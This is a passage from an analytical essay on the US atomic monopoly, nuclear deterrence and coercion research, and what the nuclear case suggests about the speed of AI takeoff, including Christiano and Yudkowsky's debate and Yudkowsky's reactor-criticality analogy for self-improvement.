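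In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked what an atomic offensive would achieve. A committee of six officers, two from each service, answered the following May, with Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force as chair. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined the first phase of the then-current war plan, TROJAN, in which bombers would attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. The United States had only 50 bombs in 1948, too few to hit each area once.

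The committee expected the attack to:

- reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently, with worse damage to oil refining
- kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, out of 28 million living in the target cities
- leave Soviet forces able to advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, until shortages of fuel and equipment slowed them
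- strengthen most Soviet citizens' will to fight, and fail to bring about a surrender by itself

The Soviet Union had kept fighting Germany after losing much of its industrial territory in 1941, and historians usually put its dead in that war at about 27 million, ten times the committee's highest figure. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the committee's conclusions but thought nobody could make a firm estimate of the psychological effects.

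The committee made these estimates under instructions to assume that every bomb would reach its target area, while a separate study looked at whether the bombers could get through. A less heavily censored copy shows that Harmon and colleagues assumed a circular error of 3,000 feet, so half the bombs would land within that distance of the aiming point. That was a plausible standard for a weapon that had damaged brick buildings at twice the distance, but the crews would still have to find the cities.

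Yet the committee called the atomic offensive the only way to do serious damage quickly to the Soviet war economy, and recommended using it early. Its officers still expected a long war, but they thought the bomb would make it easier to win.

### Baruch's plan, Eastern Europe and Berlin

A monopoly can also be valuable without a war if other governments make concessions because of it. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every plant that could make bomb material, and its inspectors would look for secret plants. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

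The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to reverse the order, so that all countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and then discuss controls. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether others were cheating. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

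Stalin had little to lose by refusing Baruch's proposal, because it threatened no consequences if he did. He had already told his scientists that Hiroshima had destroyed the "equilibrium" and that they must produce a bomb as quickly as possible. The American monopoly gave him an urgent reason to end that monopoly, and it did not make him accept American terms.

The American atomic monopoly did not keep the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe. Communists took full control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary during the monopoly, and seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Stalin had less success further south. His troops stayed in Iran past the agreed withdrawal date but left in May 1946, and Turkey never gave him the bases he wanted on the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. The bomb may have made him more cautious in both places, but Iran had also promised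 him an oil concession, and the Western powers supported both countries through ordinary diplomacy.

During the Berlin blockade, the Western allies supplied their sectors of the city by air. In July 1948 the United States sent B-29s to Britain as a warning. None could carry an atomic bomb, because the aircraft modified to do so were all with the 509th, which stayed in New Mexico. The atomic monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading a city that American troops occupied, but his forces made no serious attempt to shoot down the transport aircraft. He lifted the blockade in May 1949. His restraint is equally consistent with fear of the bomb and with a wish to avoid any war with the United States so soon after the Second World War.

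In a speech in Boston in March 1949, Winston Churchill was certain that without the American bomb Europe would already have become communist and London would have been bombarded. But in April 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, had said that the Russians would not start such a war for at least five years unless they blundered into it. If he was right, the absence of war in those years is weak evidence that the bomb prevented one.

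### How long Americans expected to be alone

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Truman announced it on 23 September, to general astonishment. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collects the predictions that Americans had made:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1952–55, with normal peacetime effort |
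| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960–65, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

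The better forecasts by physicists were off by only about two years. The CIA's forecast was much worse, given how late it was made. In September 1948 the agency expected the first Soviet test in almost five years, but it took place eleven months later. Gordin points out that "five years" remained the popular answer in 1945, 1947 and 1949, so the predicted date kept moving later. People also meant different things by "having the bomb", from understanding the design to owning a usable stockpile.

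Groves knew more than almost anyone about making a bomb, and his knowledge misled him about the Soviet Union's ability to build one. He had secretly secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he thought the ruined Soviet economy could not build the necessary industry. Gordin thinks Groves identified the right obstacles but underestimated Stalin, who could force workers to find uranium in Central Asia, strip factories from occupied Europe and ignore the needs of his own population. The Americans had no agents inside the Soviet Union to report on the work.

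Stalin had agents inside the Manhattan Project. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos who passed on the design of Fat Man. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Groves seems to have left espionage out of his forecasts entirely. But spies could not supply uranium or reactors, and Gordin says the lack of these held the Soviet project back most. The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. On that estimate, espionage shortened the monopoly by two or three years, and without it the physicists' forecasts of a Soviet bomb in 1951 would have been about right.

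### Whether four years was long enough

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Paul Christiano suggests that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would give a decisive strategic advantage, and that any other technology would need a much longer lead. His best guess is that two years would not be enough. He believes that the bomb took about four years to develop and that atomic bombs would take another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives, at a time when the economy took about 20 years to double. He makes these claims tentatively and asks readers who know the history to correct him.

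He is right about two years. In the summer of 1947 the United States had at most 13 bombs by the official count and about 20 aircraft to carry them, and its assembly teams had not yet rehearsed a war. Whether he is right about four years depends on how one judges the American position in 1949, when the country had more than ten times as many bombs.

One reader who replied to the post doubted that the Americans could have dropped even a single bomb on the Soviet Union, because their propeller-driven bombers were slow and easy targets for the new jet fighters. Weapons and Warfare's *B-29 and B-36* agrees that the B-29 and its successor, the B-50, were too slow to avoid jets. But the Soviets probably would not have stopped every bomber across such a large country. Still, the threat from jets means that the Harmon committee's estimate, which assumed no losses on the way to the targets, was close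 to the best result the Americans could hope for in the first month.

The Soviet army is a more serious problem for Christiano's argument. Even a perfect atomic attack would have left it able to invade Western Europe, so an American president who threatened Moscow in 1949 would also have put allies such as France at risk. After an invasion, the United States would have had to bomb or liberate the countries it was trying to protect, or accept their loss.

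In a comment, Christiano says the United States probably did have a decisive advantage and could, for example, have prevented the Soviet Union from developing nuclear weapons, a more modest goal than conquest. But another reader replies that much of the Soviet programme was at secret sites. The Americans were badly wrong about how far it had progressed, so they could hardly have been confident of finding and destroying all of it. If bombing did not reach the plants, they would have needed a Soviet surrender or an occupation to stop the programme, and the Harmon committee expected the first month of bombing to produce neither.

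Christiano's case is stronger after that first month. The United States built 264 more bombs in 1950, its factories were out of reach of any large Soviet attack, and the Soviet army would have been running short of fuel. The United States would probably have won a long war. But the war would have killed millions of people and might have begun with the loss of most of Western Europe, so this advantage was very different from being able to dictate terms.

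Christiano's comparison with other technologies also needs more evidence. One reader argues that four years of progress in fighter aircraft, tanks or codebreaking, given to one side, would have changed the outcome of the Second World War. This is plausible, at least for aircraft, because weapons improved very quickly during the war. Neither Christiano nor the reader measures how long a lead in any of these would have been needed to change the outcome. A lead in atomic bombs was much less useful at first than a lead in aircraft, because the leader had so few bombs.

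Finally, nobody in Washington knew that the lead would last only four years. A government planning to exploit it had to choose between acting early, with few bombs, and waiting for a larger stockpile at the risk of a Soviet bomb. Official forecasts made waiting look better. If the Soviet Union had got its first bomb in mid-1953, the date the CIA thought most probable, the United States would already have had about a thousand, and Christiano's claim would be much easier to defend.

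### Preventive war and ultimatum

Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. One reader of Christiano's post mentions John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the plutonium bomb. Von Neumann thought that war with the Soviet Union was certain and that it would be less destructive if it came before the Soviets had many bombs. His best-known remark, that if someone proposed bombing them tomorrow he would ask why not today, comes from his 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine. The obituary dates it to 1950, after the monopoly had ended, so the remark is good evidence of his general attitude but not of advice he gave Truman during the monopoly.

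The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union rather than launch a surprise attack. In articles and speeches between 1945 and 1948, he argued that the Western powers should press the Soviets to accept international control of atomic energy, and be ready to go to war if they refused. He thought Stalin would probably give way. Russell later denied having favoured preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he said it was entirely true that he had. He explained that he had hoped the Russians would yield, but that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have their bluff called.

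Any ultimatum would have added a penalty for refusing Baruch's plan, which the plan itself lacked, but Stalin had reason to doubt that the Americans would carry out the threat. His spies may have told him that the United States had few bombs, and he could see that it had sent most of its army home.

Truman was reluctant to use atomic weapons again, but he did not rule it out. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, he reminded his advisers that the bomb killed women, children and unarmed people, and said they could not treat it like an ordinary military weapon. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the remark in his diary. That September, Truman told Forrestal, the secretary of defense, that he prayed he would never have to decide to use the bomb again, but that he would if necessary. He was thinking of a war that someone else had started.

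In April 1950 Truman's advisers rejected preventive war in NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy. They argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender and would leave it able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. They also objected on moral and political grounds, because many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant. A democracy that began such a war would have had trouble keeping the support of its public and allies.

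One reply to Christiano's post attributes American restraint to ignorance, good values or both. No one can tell from the records how much of the restraint came from values and how much from military weakness. Truman's moral objections seem to have been sincere, but he never had to hold to them against advisers who could promise a quick and easy victory.

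## How fast nuclear weapons changed relations between states

When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, American planners still expected a war between the two countries to be long and to end with one side winning. Twenty years later, neither government believed that. In those years, engineers had built much bigger bombs and the missiles and submarines to carry them, while governments had slowly worked out what such weapons could be used for.

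### From fission to a secure second strike

A *secure second strike* is a nuclear force that can still retaliate after a surprise attack. This stage is the hardest to assign a date to because no single test or launch created it.

| Stage | Date | Time since previous stage | Time since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| German chemists observe fission | December 1938 | | |
| First use, at Hiroshima | August 1945 | 6 years 8 months | |
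| American stockpile passes 200 bombs | 1950 | About 5 years | About 5 years |
| First hydrogen bomb test, by the United States | November 1952 | About 2 years | 7 years 3 months |
| First successful test of an intercontinental missile, by the Soviet Union | August 1957 | 4 years 9 months | 12 years |
| Secure second strike on both sides | About 1967 | About 10 years | About 22 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | July 1968 | About 1 year | 22 years 11 months |
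| The treaty enters into force | March 1970 | 1 year 8 months | 24 years 7 months |

Progress towards the bomb was slow until 1942 and then very fast. Physicists in at least six countries independently saw that fission might make a bomb possible, according to *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), a computer scientist's essay on Richard Rhodes's history of the project. Yet almost four years passed before General Groves took charge of the American effort in September 1942. The project then went from pen-and-paper calculations to a successful test in less than three years. Much of the money was spent to save time, since the project often pursued several methods at once in case some failed.

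The hydrogen bomb, first tested only seven years after Hiroshima, did more than the atomic bomb to make a single weapon capable of destroying a large city. The first American device released about 10.4 million tons of TNT equivalent, some 650 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The radius of blast damage grows with roughly the cube root of the energy, so the radius would be nearly 9 times as large and the area about 75 times. Hiroshima lost 4.7 square miles, so the same degree of destruction would have covered about 350 square miles, more than the land area of New York City. But the device weighed more than 70 tons, too much for any bomber to carry. In 1954 the United States tested designs that aircraft could deliver, and in November 1955 the Soviet Union dropped a comparable bomb from an aircraft.

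The date of the first intercontinental missile is similarly misleading. Such a missile could cross between the Soviet Union and the United States in about half an hour, while a bomber needed many hours. After the Soviet test of 1957, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds. In 1961 they learned that it had only a handful ready to fire, compared with about forty American ones.

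The United States could hide part of its nuclear force at sea from November 1960, when its first missile submarine went on patrol. The Soviet Union took several years longer to protect its missiles, first by putting hundreds of them in underground silos and later by sending comparable submarines to sea. In a public speech in September 1967, Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, said that the Soviet Union could destroy the United States even after an American first strike. The speech is a convenient marker for when the Soviet Union had this ability, though its force had been growing towards that point for years and some scholars doubt that the force was ever fully secure.

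Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them, and the five that had tested them by 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament. It was the first general agreement on which countries could have the bomb, and it came 22 years after Baruch presented his plan to the United Nations. Two of the five, France and China, did not join until 1992.

### The nuclear revolution

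In 1946, the year after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to prevent them. In *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, Walt lists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz among the scholars who developed this idea into a theory. They argued that a state with nuclear weapons can protect its independence without being able to defeat an attacker, by threatening to inflict more damage than any attacker would accept.

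In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis traced the change to three features of a war between countries with large arsenals. The destruction would be enormous, both sides would suffer it, and it could happen within days or even hours.

Jervis's argument depends on two meanings of winning a war. A country may end up better off than it was before the war, or only better off than if it had given in to the enemy's demands. Britain and France did not win the Second World War in the first sense, but fighting was much better for them than living under the Nazis. Jervis argued that no country could win an all-out nuclear war in either sense. Almost any concession that avoided the war would be better than fighting it, so each side has reason to be cautious and to leave the other a way out.

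The speed of nuclear war matters because a country losing a conventional war can usually stop before the damage becomes unbearable. In a nuclear war, nobody could count on having time to negotiate. Hydrogen bombs and missiles created this danger, which is one reason to date the revolution to the 1960s. The United States had about 170 atomic bombs in 1949, but they were carried by slow bombers and did not pose the same danger.

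Waltz drew the most optimistic conclusion, calling nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace" in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990). In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he pointed to India and Pakistan, which had fought three wars before their nuclear tests of May 1998 and, he said, enjoyed a prolonged peace afterwards. But the two countries fought at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, and hundreds died on each side. Soviet and Chinese troops had also clashed on their border in 1969, when both countries had the bomb. Nuclear weapons did not prevent these conflicts, though they may have kept them small.

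Some of the caution also came earlier than the theory requires. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, whose forces were still vulnerable to a first strike. Jervis noted that, as more evidence emerged, the crisis looked more like a compromise and less like an American victory. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that President Kennedy concluded at the height of the crisis that superiority was of no use. An American attack might have destroyed nearly all the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States, but Kennedy could not be sure of destroying every one. Fear of losing a few cities was enough to restrain him, several years before the Soviet Union could have retaliated with certainty.

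### Would there have been peace without the bomb?

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the bomb made little difference. He gave four other reasons why the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight a third world war. Both remembered the second, which had killed some 50 million people. Both were largely satisfied with what they had won in it. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct attacks on great powers. Leaders on both sides believed that a small war could easily grow into a very destructive one, even if nobody used nuclear weapons.

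Mueller thinks American industry alone would have deterred Stalin. During the war the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, nearly 2,000 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots while fighting two enemies of its own. Even if the Soviet army had overrun Western Europe, he argues, it would have held large conquests but, like Japan after Pearl Harbor, had no way to stop the Americans from mobilising against it. He compares nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to a jump from the fifth. The higher jump may be more frightening, but anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will avoid both.

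Jervis replied that countries can survive a major conventional war. The Second World War destroyed the German, Italian and Japanese regimes, but most of their people lived and many later prospered. The Allies won, and the Soviet Union gained territory and influence that its leaders may have thought worth the losses. Conventional wars can also be short. Germany defeated France in weeks in 1940, and Israel won in six days in 1967, so a government can persuade itself that it will win the next war quickly and with few losses. Without nuclear weapons, each side would have kept looking for a way to do so.

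This is the better argument for the later Cold War, when a government planning a short war in Europe could not ignore the risk of losing its own cities. Mueller's is stronger for the years just after 1945, when the Soviet Union was exhausted, the United States had few bombs, and the Harmon committee did not expect those bombs to stop the Soviet army. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences points out in *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* that nobody can prove what would have happened without nuclear weapons. The Academy thinks their main contribution was to leave no doubt about how bad a war would be.

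The dates of the crises give Jervis some support. The most dangerous confrontations between the superpowers, over Berlin in 1948 and 1961 and over Cuba in 1962, came before both had secure forces. When Jervis wrote in 1988, there had been no severe crisis for more than 25 years, unless one counts the alert during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. But by then the two sides had also settled who controlled what in Europe, which is the kind of contentment Mueller had in mind.

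### Why the superpowers kept competing

If neither side could win a nuclear war, neither had much reason to care who had more warheads. Yet the American stockpile grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 30,000 in 1967, and the Soviet Union later built even more.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press take this competition as evidence against the nuclear revolution. In a passage quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), they write that both superpowers understood the benefits of being ahead and "neither was willing to risk falling behind". *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* summarises studies by Lieber and Press and by Brendan Green and Austin Long, which found that states repeatedly tried to make their rivals' nuclear forces less able to survive an attack. For example, the United States tracked Soviet submarines and built missiles accurate enough to hit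 silos.

Jervis knew that officials thought this way. He quoted a secret 1972 White House memorandum that called for enough forces to ensure the United States would emerge from a nuclear war in noticeably better shape than the Soviet Union. He thought this was a mistake, because a country could be in better shape than its enemy and still bitterly regret the war.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Jervis mainly explained how states with secure forces ought to behave. Continued competition cannot show that he was wrong about that, though it does refute the prediction that such states would compete less. Lieber and Press also have a deeper objection, that competing was sensible because a force that is secure today may not be secure after the enemy improves its sensors and missiles. If they are right, each side had to keep working to maintain the condition that began in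 1967.

A stable nuclear balance may make smaller wars more likely, because two sides confident that neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight with conventional weapons. This idea is known as the *stability-instability paradox*. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, tested it on a new dataset of nuclear capabilities and found that several measures of stability were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict.

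### Do nuclear threats work?

Deterrence means discouraging an enemy from doing something. Compellence means making an enemy do something, such as withdraw from territory or release prisoners. A country that could reliably compel others with nuclear weapons would have something close to a decisive advantage, so the record of nuclear threats meant to compel is a useful test of how decisive the weapons are.

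American political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. They published their finding in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and developed it in *Standoffs* (2017), a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion. Each challenger demanded a material change and threatened force, though most did not mention nuclear weapons. Some threats came from several countries together, so the 210 threats involve 242 pairs of challenger and target. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

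| Challenger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | 20 per cent |
| Has no nuclear weapons | 32 per cent |
| Has nuclear weapons and the target has none | 16 per cent |
| All other pairs | 33 per cent |

Sechser and Fuhrmann then used a statistical model to control for conventional strength, past conflicts, what was at stake and whether the challenger had made a show of force. The estimated chance of success fell from 41 to 29 per cent when the challenger had nuclear weapons, but the difference was not statistically significant. They got similar results when they counted warheads, looked only at cases after 1945, or accepted partial compliance as success.

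They explain the result by what nuclear weapons can and can't do. A country cannot use them to seize a city intact or rescue hostages. Carrying out a nuclear threat would bring an international backlash out of proportion to most disputes, so the target has little reason to believe the threat. In 1968 North Korea, which then had no nuclear weapons, refused an American demand to release the crew of the spy ship *Pueblo*, although releasing them would have been a small concession.

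The evidence is limited because only 49 of the 242 pairs involved a nuclear challenger. Ten of those 49 threats succeeded. If the 49 were independent, the usual margin of error would put the true success rate between about 11 and 34 per cent. They aren't independent, because the dataset counts one demand on Serbia in 1998 separately for the United States, Britain and France. The data therefore make a large benefit from nuclear weapons unlikely, but they don't show that the weapons do harm. We can also learn little from them about the American monopoly, because the list of failures contains no American threat before 1964.

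Matthew Kroenig (2013) reached the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published in the same journal issue as their 2013 article. He studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, taken from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, and found that the side with more of them was more likely to win. He argued that a superior state would suffer somewhat less in a nuclear war, so it can run a slightly greater risk of one and push harder. He thinks this holds even when both sides have a secure second strike.

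The two studies reach different conclusions largely because they count different events. Kroenig asked who got the better outcome in a crisis, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether a target obeyed a demand. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that about 85 per cent of the crises in Kroenig's source contain no coercive threat. For example, the source records an American victory over the Soviet Union in the Congo in 1964, when American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages and the Soviets only protested. Many studies also count the Gulf War of 1991 as an American success, but the American threat failed, because Iraq left Kuwait only after a war.

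The way Kroenig counted also affects his result. He turned 20 crises into 52 observations by splitting them into pairs of countries and entering each pair twice, once from each side. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, compare this to an exit poll that lists every voter twice. They also object to his treatment of the Berlin crisis of 1961, where he compared the Soviet arsenal separately with those of Britain and France, as if the United States would not have defended them. This produces four observations in favour of superiority from a crisis that the American side lost even though it had nuclear superiority. When they allowed for alliances, the effect of superiority disappeared.

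Kroenig opened the exchange by questioning Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. In some of their models, countries with weaker conventional forces did better at making threats, which he called bizarre. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that weak states often have good reasons to resist strong ones, and that a surprising result is not a reason to discard data.

A success rate can also hide an advantage because it ignores how much a state demanded. Suppose a nuclear state demands a whole disputed province, a state without nuclear weapons demands a third of a similar one, and each succeeds half the time. Their success rates are equal, but the nuclear state gains three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear states picked harder disputes, and found that 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent of other states' demands. But this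 compares the subjects of demands, not their size. A reviewer in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15* raised another problem, that ambitious or threatened countries are more likely to build nuclear weapons.

Later work has moved away from counting warheads. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins and colleagues reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that the apparent benefit of nuclear superiority depended heavily on the choice of statistical model. An assured second-strike capability was much more consistently associated with winning crises. An article from South Asian Voices suggests that superiority may also explain the crises between India and Pakistan since 2001 less well than the earlier crises in Kroenig's data.

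Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, point out that both camps mostly studied disputes in which nobody threatened to use nuclear weapons. They found only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945 and judged three successful: those by the United States against Japan in 1945 and in the Cuban missile crisis, and by the Soviet Union against China in 1969. That is a success rate of 30 per cent, but historians dispute whether the bomb caused Japan's surrender. Without that case, the rate is two out of nine, or 22 per cent.

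In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) distinguish threats that a target could foresee from those that surprise it. A government that expects a nuclear threat and enters the dispute anyway has already accepted the risk, so it is hard to frighten. Japan had made its plans without knowing that the atomic bomb existed, which no later country could do. If the distinction is right, a new weapon has its greatest coercive power when it first appears and loses much of that power once other governments plan for it.

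### The norm against nuclear use

Nuclear states have refrained from using nuclear weapons even against countries that had none, which fear of retaliation does not explain. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, nor did China against Vietnam in 1979. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders gradually came to regard nuclear weapons as unacceptable to use, even where they might have been militarily convenient.

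In August 1945 there was no taboo against using nuclear weapons. Truman already felt uneasy about the bomb, but in November 1950, during the Korean War, he told reporters that its use had always been under active consideration. Eisenhower's government tried to have nuclear weapons treated as ordinary ones. A 1953 policy paper said that in a war they would be as available as other munitions, and in 1955 Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

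Opinion was turning against nuclear weapons. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and protests against testing spread through many countries. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. According to Tannenwald, by the Vietnam War American officials found it hard even to discuss using nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no senior official who suggested using them during the Kosovo crisis of 1999.

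Moral revulsion is difficult to separate from prudence as a reason for not using nuclear weapons. Leaders may also have feared setting a precedent, alarming their allies or drawing in the Soviet Union, and they often had no suitable targets. Habit could also have contributed, whichever of these reasons applied. A habit of restraint can only form over years in which leaders could have used the weapons, so this change could not have been quick.

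### World output after 1945

Christiano defines takeoff by how quickly the world economy doubles. By that measure, the atomic bomb may appear at first to have had an effect, because growth was faster after 1950. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 1.8 per cent a year between 1913 and 1950, and by about 4.9 per cent between 1950 and 1973. The doubling time fell from about 39 years to between 14 and 15.

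The bomb did not cause the postwar economic boom, which economists usually credit to recovery from the war, freer trade, cheap oil and the spread of techniques that American firms already used. Japan and West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons, grew faster than the United States, which had most of the world's. Growth slowed after 1973 while the arsenals remained huge. Even at the height of the boom, the world economy grew far too slowly to double in four years. Nuclear power, the main civilian use of fission, first supplied a public grid in 1954 and has always provided less than a fifth of the world's electricity.

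A weapon can transform politics without affecting economic output because its influence comes from what would happen if someone used it. A missile in its silo produces nothing, so economic statistics record what it cost to build and maintain, but not the war that a government decided not to start. If the superpowers had fought a nuclear war, growth figures would have shown a collapse. The cost of the weapons can also be modest. The essay on Rhodes's history puts the entire Manhattan Project at almost 1 per cent of one year's American output, spread over several years.

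### Which changes were fast

The Soviet and American governments changed their priorities within weeks of Hiroshima, and within a year the United Nations was debating international control. Weapons also improved quickly, with the hydrogen bomb arriving seven years after Hiroshima and the intercontinental missile twelve years after.

The great powers took about two decades to settle into mutual deterrence, and the norm against using nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took at least as long to establish. That is slow compared with the three years Groves needed to build the bomb, but fast given that great powers had fought each other for centuries and now could no longer hope to gain by it. Nuclear weapons did not cause a takeoff in world output.

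## What the nuclear case can and cannot tell us about the speed of AI takeoff

People who cite the atomic bomb in debates about AI rarely spell out the argument. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The atomic bomb was a sudden jump in capability.
2. The jump gave decisive power to the country that made it.
3. AI resembles the bomb in the respects that made the bomb sudden and decisive.
4. So AI may bring sudden, decisive power to whoever builds it first.

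History strongly supports the claim that nuclear weapons were a sudden jump if the measure is energy per kilogram or the number of aircraft needed to destroy a city, but gives it little support if the measure is cost or the area burned in a raid. The claim that they gave the United States decisive power is weaker. The bombs were one of several causes of Japan's surrender, and four years of atomic monopoly did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union. Most of the debate is about whether AI resembles the bomb, which the history of the 1940s can't settle.

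### Whether a crude version comes first

Paul Christiano argues for a slow takeoff because a crude version of something is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first, and a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the world. He thinks this pattern has held very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He would accept the arguments for a jump in AI if they were nearly as strong as those for a jump in explosives. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

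Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this at length online, with Yudkowsky answering Christiano's essay passage by passage. The essay also argues that investors have a strong economic reason to fund the intermediate steps toward very powerful AI. If somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier an investor could have spent half as much on an AI that merely transformed it, and collected six months of enormous profits.

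Yudkowsky replies that cruder versions of a technology may exist without mattering, because 95 per cent of a technology need not have even 10 per cent of its effect. He says the reactor at the University of Chicago was almost critical only an hour before it became the first to go critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed of their eventual plane. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

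Yudkowsky's favourite example is that chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build reactors. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimps for their ability to do science, so a small change could produce a large gain that had not been exploited before. He expects AI companies to find such gains early because they are trying to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky accepts that this makes a difference, but thinks the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities.

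The atomic bomb does not fit either man's account neatly. A crude version did come first, since less than 2 per cent of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb underwent fission and far better weapons followed. But nuclear weapons were exceptional because the first step was so large. Even a very wasteful atomic bomb was thousands of times more powerful for its weight than any other explosive.

Physicists could also calculate in advance roughly how big that step would be. Within weeks of the discovery of fission, more than six years before the first test, they had worked out how much energy it releases. Engineers, by contrast, improved the steam engine largely by trial and error between 1698, when Thomas Savery patented a steam pump, and 1824, when Sadi Carnot published his theory of the most efficient possible heat engine. AI is closer to the steam engine in this respect, because developers have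 no theory for predicting what a new system will be able to do. That makes gradual improvement plausible, but it also means that nobody could calculate where a jump would come.

### The reactor example

Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objects that feedback does not work so smoothly, and gives a nuclear reactor as his example.

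When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split others. The *multiplication factor* is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If it is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is above one, the reaction grows. A reactor that starts with 1,000 neutrons and has a factor of *k* will contain 1,000 × *k*ⁿ neutrons after *n* generations. Yudkowsky compares factors of 0.999 and 1.001:

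| Generations | Neutrons left if the factor is 0.999 | Neutrons if the factor is 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 3,000 | 50 | About 20,000 |
| 5,000 | 7 | About 148,000 |
| 10,000 | Almost certainly none | About 22 million |

The two factors differ by only 0.2 per cent, but the chain reaction dies out in one reactor and grows uncontrollably in the other. Yudkowsky thinks an AI's improvements to itself might similarly peter out in one version and lead to further improvements in the next.

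How quickly this happens depends on the length of a generation. In a graphite reactor, a neutron typically causes the next fission within about a thousandth of a second, so 10,000 generations would take about ten seconds. If each round of AI improvement took a month, 10,000 rounds would take more than 800 years, and a factor of 1.001 would make AI only 1.2 per cent better each year. A fast takeoff therefore requires much shorter rounds or a factor well above one. With monthly rounds and a factor of 1.5, AI would improve about 130-fold in a year. Yudkowsky has reasons to expect short rounds. Developers could run a working system on a hundred times as many chips, and the system might do some of its thinking thousands of times faster than a person.

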